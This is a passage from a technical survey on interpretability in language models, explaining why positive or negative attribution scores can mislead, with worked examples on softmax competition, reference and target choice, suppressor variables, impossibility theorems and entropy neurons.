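A positive contribution to a position's attention score doesn't always increase the attention it gets, because positions compete in the softmax. Suppose two positions each have a score of 2, and therefore half the attention each. If a feature adds 1 to the first score and 3 to the second, the first position's share falls to 12%. Explaining why a head attends to one position may therefore require looking at the positive and negative contributions to the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these contributions but have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory ones.

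Routes through several layers of attention are too numerous to list, so Kamath and colleagues use features of the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoder features. Each edge then crosses only one layer, and opposing attention heads within an edge become visible. But the steps through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so the edges for those steps may be accurate only near the original activations.

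### Automatic grouping

Researchers usually group similar features by hand to make a graph easier to read. If a group contains both features that promote an output and features that suppress it, their effects can cancel when the whole group is changed. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the grouping for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and try to keep promoting and suppressing neurons in separate groups.

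They describe each neuron by two lists of signed numbers: how much each input token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the five highest logits. For every pair of neurons, they compare the input lists and the output lists separately, set negative similarities to zero, and take the harmonic mean. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.3, the ordinary average is 0.3, but the harmonic mean is 0 because the negative similarity is set to zero. When they sorted neurons into 16 groups this way, 0.1% of pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

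Effects can still cancel before the grouping, because Arora and colleagues first select neurons by their contribution to the sum of the five logits. A neuron that raises the logit for "Austin" by 1 and lowers another of the five by 1 contributes nothing to the sum, although it raises "Austin" by 2 relative to the other token.

On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found a group that opposes the names of southern capitals. Removing it raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. This more than doubles the odds, although the change in probability is small because the probability was already high.

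Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that can lead the model to give harmful medical advice, which it did in 28% of responses. They correlated each group's attribution with the rate of harmful advice across 150 versions of the prompt. They then set each group's activations to zero or doubled them on the original prompt:

| Automatic label | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful advice, group set to zero | Harmful advice, group doubled |
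|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

Only the first two groups behaved as expected from their correlations. "Medication safety deflection" sounds protective and has a negative correlation, yet removing it eliminated harmful advice. "Urgent medication reminders" shows the same reversal, and Arora and colleagues suggest that it is responsible for following instructions in general. A group like that could be more active on safer versions of the prompt and still be necessary for the harmful answer.

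## What a plus or minus sign does not establish

Most of the errors described so far come from dropping a sign or letting opposite signs cancel. Scores that keep their signs and add up exactly can still mislead, because each sign depends on choices that the scores don't show.

### Changing the reference

In a linear model, the usual score for an input is its weight times its difference from the reference. Integrated gradients gives this result, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. Suppose the target score is F = 2u − v, and two tokens have the one-number embeddings u = 3 and v = 1:

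| Reference (u, v) | F at the reference | Score of u | Score of v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | +6 | −1 | +5 |
| (4, 2) | 6 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

Changing the reference flips both signs, although F rises with u in either case. The negative score for u means only that u is lower than its reference value.

The sign of a word's attribution can depend on the reference the word is compared with. In a film review, "good" should support a favorable verdict when the reference is a masked token, but oppose it when the reference is "excellent". Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average input, samples from the training data and paraphrases among the common references, and these can give different signs.

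Preparing a reference prompt can also change it. *XU-RS* cuts or pads each reference prompt to the length of the original prompt, then processes it with the original's padding and position settings. The model's uncertainty width may differ between this prepared version and the same prompt in its normal form. The scores can then add up exactly to the difference in width between the original prompt and the prepared reference, which is not the difference the researcher meant to explain.

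### Changing the target score

A token's logit can rise while its probability falls. Suppose a component adds 1 to the target token's logit, nothing to the logit of rival A and 3 to the logit of rival C:

| | Without the component | With the component |
|---|---|---|
| Target's logit | 2 | 3 |
| Target's lead over A | 1 | 2 |
| Target's lead over C | 2 | 0 |
| Target's probability | 67% | 47% |

The component scores +1 if the target score is the logit or the lead over A, but −2 if it is the lead over C. Each lead is a logit difference, so it accounts for only one rival. The log-probability accounts for all of them, and here it falls by 0.35.

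Any normalized target score can behave this way. In an example from *XU-RS*, answer C has a raw value of 0.6 and the total over all answer sets is 1.2, so C's width starts at 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. Raising answer A's raw value by 0.3 increases the total to 1.5, which lowers C's width to 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. A token that raises A's raw value in this way would get a negative score for C's width without changing C's raw value.

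Oskin measured how often the choice of target changes the direction of an effect in real models. Oskin removed a prediction's top contributors, then compared the drop in the target's raw logit with the drop in its margin, its lead over the strongest competitor. The table shows how often the two disagreed in direction, at the median and at the worst number of components removed. The last column counts the times the median raw drop got smaller as Oskin removed more components.

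| Model | Target logit | Disagreement, median | Disagreement, worst | Raw drop got smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 12.3 | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.6 | 5% | 17% | 0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 5.3 | 30% | 40% | 2 |
| GPT-2 124M | −77.8 | 39% | 45% | 4 |

The drop in the margin never got smaller. In GPT-2, using the raw logit to judge whether a removal helped or hurt the prediction is only about as accurate as guessing.

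Oskin attributes the disagreement to normalization, which scales up every logit after a removal. This doesn't fully fit GPT-2, because scaling up a logit of −77.8 makes it lower, which would exaggerate the drop instead of reversing it. Components that lower all logits together are a likelier cause. If one contributes −1 to the target's logit and −3 to the competitor's, removing it raises the target's logit by 1 but cuts the margin by 2. The component therefore supports the prediction despite its negative raw contribution.

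A sign that is consistent across the whole vocabulary can still be misleading. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in Pythia 410M that lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. The neuron moves the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text, not further away as one would expect, because the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants.

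### Ablation effects with the opposite sign

Many researchers report the effect of an ablation as the value afterward minus the value before. A component that supports the output then gets a negative number, which is easy to mistake for inhibition.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated one feature at a time and measured the change in features of later layers. In the main experiment, 120 source features had 52,116 strong and consistent effects. The paper calls 80.1% of these effects inhibitory, and its subtitle lists "inhibitory dominance" among the findings. The inhibitory share ranged from 65% to 89% across four combinations of model and data.

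Kendiukhov calls an effect inhibitory when ablating the source lowers the target's activation, which means the source supports the target. He interprets these effects as later features losing information they need, and his examples describe one feature driving another. For instance, a DNA repair feature drives a DNA damage response feature with an effect of −1.87. He calls roughly 20% of effects excitatory and attributes them to ablations that release the target from suppression, so these are the inhibitory ones in the usual sense. The data therefore show that most of the effects are supportive.

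Even a correct plus sign doesn't show that the underlying connections are positive. If feature A inhibits B and B inhibits C, ablating A raises B and lowers C, so A supports C even though both connections are inhibitory. The ablation measures A's total effect on C along all routes, so it can't distinguish this case from a direct positive connection.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can also get a negative weight because it helps to remove noise. Suppose a classifier has to recover a class z, which is +1 or −1, from two measurements:

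x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here η is noise that has nothing to do with the class, so x₂ alone is useless for predicting it. A linear model computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁z + (w₁ + w₂)η

To return z whatever the noise, the model needs w₁ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 0, so w₂ must be −1. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, a term unrelated to the suppressing heads and neurons described earlier. The table gives the contributions for two inputs that both belong to class +1:

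| Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 2 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

In the second row, the measurement that contains the class gets a negative score, and the one that contains only noise gets a positive score. Dropping the signs doesn't help. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that weights of 1 and −1 suggest that both measurements contribute equally.

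Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze a more general version of this example, which goes back to work by Haufe and colleagues in 2014. The noise in the two measurements has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear estimate of the noise in x₁, given x₂, is (c s₁/s₂)x₂. The optimal classifier subtracts this estimate:

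f = α[x₁ − (c s₁/s₂)x₂]

where α is a positive constant. The weight of x₂ is negative if c is positive and positive if c is negative, so its sign depends only on how the noise is correlated. Its size can mislead too. With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the weight of x₂ is 2.4 times as large as that of x₁.

Wilming and colleagues derive what common methods give for this classifier. Gradients, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) all assign importance to x₂ whenever c isn't zero. A deletion test does the same, because the classifier gets worse without x₂. Layer-wise relevance propagation also reduces to the weights in a linear model, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes. One method that gives x₂ zero is the "pattern" approach, which measures the covariance between each input and the model's output:

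Cov(x₂, f) = α[c s₁s₂ − (c s₁/s₂)s₂²] = 0

This works because the method uses the statistics of the data as well as the model's weights.

Whether a nonzero score for x₂ is an error depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes influence on the model's decision from a statistical relation to the target. In the example, x₂ influences the decision but by itself has no relation to the class. It becomes informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ = 3, then x₂ = 2 implies class +1 and x₂ = 4 implies class −1. With x₁ held fixed, a higher x₂ is evidence against class +1, so the negative weight is correct, but it misleads a reader who takes it to describe x₂ alone.

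Language models may contain similar cases. Cunningham and Cirone suggested that the first token in a text cancels noise that an attention head collects from irrelevant tokens. If so, this token could get a negative score without being evidence against the predicted word. The formulas from Wilming and colleagues cover only a linear classifier with two features, so they don't show how common this is in language models.

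### Does a positive score mean that more would help?

People often take a positive score to mean that raising a feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs.
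- **Linearity:** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For a model that is such a sum, together they mean that each score must equal the feature's own function at the actual value, minus that function's average over the references. The score therefore contains no information about what happens just above or below the actual value.

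Suppose a feature has the value 0 and the reference is 2. The table gives the outputs of two models, which follow straight lines between these points:

| Feature value | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Output of model B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The feature has a score of 0 − (−1) = +1 in both models. Raising the feature slightly from 0 raises model A's output but lowers model B's, and nobody can tell from the score which model it describes.

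The theorem extends this construction to any pair of local behaviors, under two assumptions. First, the references must include values outside the neighborhood of interest, such as 2 in this example. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that combine either local behavior with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

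Now take any rule that uses only the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let p be the rule's lowest success rate on any model whose output rises, and q its lowest success rate on any model whose output falls. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves ½ + ½. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all, so a score of zero doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant.

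These are worst-case rates, and trained networks might be easier to interpret. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then varied single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

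Some of the failure on tabular data probably comes from the choice of reference. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with zero, which was each feature's average after rescaling. A feature can't be below its minimum, so using the minimum gives the score the same sign as the average slope along the path. With the average as the reference, the score and the slope have opposite signs for every feature below its average, even in a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models from their result, but recovering the direction even there requires dividing the score by the feature's difference from the reference.

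They also calculate an average error rate for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and conclude that at x = 1 the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. For example, f(x) = x² − x has a slope of +1 at x = 1, but with references of 0.77 and −0.77 the score is about −0.6. However, the calculation is valid only if the references average zero, which the proposition doesn't require. A single reference of 0.8 also meets the proposition's conditions, and with n = 2 the sign would then be wrong only about 2% of the time.

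One reply to the theorem is that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, as Sarpong and Commey argue. On this view, the +1 in the example is a correct comparison of the output at 0 with the output at 2, and the mistake is to treat it as a slope. This seems right, but the theorem is still an objection to treating the scores as slopes, which is common.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then testing it directly. A gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a small enough change. For larger changes, researchers can run the model on many altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs can detect whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The test never raises a false alarm and finds over 90% of real effects, but the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of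 features.

In language models, the result matters more for activations than for words. Nobody can raise a word by 5%, and the usual question is what happens without it, which is already a comparison with a reference. But researchers do turn activations up and down. Li and colleagues doubled the activations of neurons that scored well under integrated gradients with a reference of zero. Those scores describe only the range from zero to the actual activation, so they couldn't establish what doubling would do. The improvement Li and colleagues found suggests that the direction of the effect often persists beyond that range.

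*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in a separate theorem that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The core of the proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, needs only the Rashomon property, meaning roughly that many different models fit the same data about equally well.

### Entropy neurons: large vectors with almost no logit score

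Some components barely affect any token's logit directly but still change the model's probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues studied one such group, called entropy neurons, in the last feed-forward layer. These neurons add long vectors to the residual stream in directions that the output projection maps to nearly zero. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalization moves all the logits closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of the tokens hardly changes.

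Suppose a toy residual stream has three dimensions, the output directions of two tokens are (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0), and normalization divides by the stream's length. A neuron writes (0, 0, 12):

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Final vector | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 12) |
| Length | 5 | 13 |
| Logits | 8 and 6 | 3.08 and 2.31 |
| Probability of the first token | 88% | 68% |

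Direct logit attribution does not account for the change in length, so it gives the neuron a score of 0 for both tokens. The other components' scores still add up to exactly 3.08 and 2.31. A ranking by norm would put the neuron first, since its vector is more than twice as long as everything else combined.

This mechanism is possible in GPT-2 small because, as Stolfo and colleagues found, the output projection maps about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream to nearly zero. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. Training penalizes large weights, so the neurons' long output vectors suggest that the model benefits from them.

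To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the model's loss, then repeated the test with the normalization scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and sometimes most of it. This is strong evidence that the entropy neurons act through normalization. The same pattern appeared in models from several other families, including Llama 2 7B.

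The absolute change in loss doesn't show whether a neuron helps, which depends on the prediction. One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" to follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss.

The neuron is also active when a text repeats itself, which makes the next token easy to predict. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the original sequence. The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the probability is spread, fell by up to 70%. So without the cap, the neuron was making the model much less confident.

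Models without normalization can't use this mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* examines the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Ablating them removed the entropy difference between the original model and a version without normalization, but a loss difference of about 2% remained. The paper concludes that losing these neurons doesn't fully explain why models without normalization are overconfident.

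Entropy neurons may not explain other differences in confidence either. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and in versions with further training, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. The evidence is limited because the paper identifies the neurons from their weights, and further training could make the neurons more or less active while leaving those weights almost unchanged.

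Many neurons with long output vectors act directly on particular tokens, so a large norm alone doesn't identify an entropy neuron. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that combine a large norm with a nearly uniform effect across the vocabulary. The norm also doesn't show whether a neuron raises or lowers confidence. If the toy stream already contained (4, 3, 12), a neuron that wrote (0, 0, −12) would have the same norm as the earlier neuron but would raise the first token's probability from 68% to 88%.
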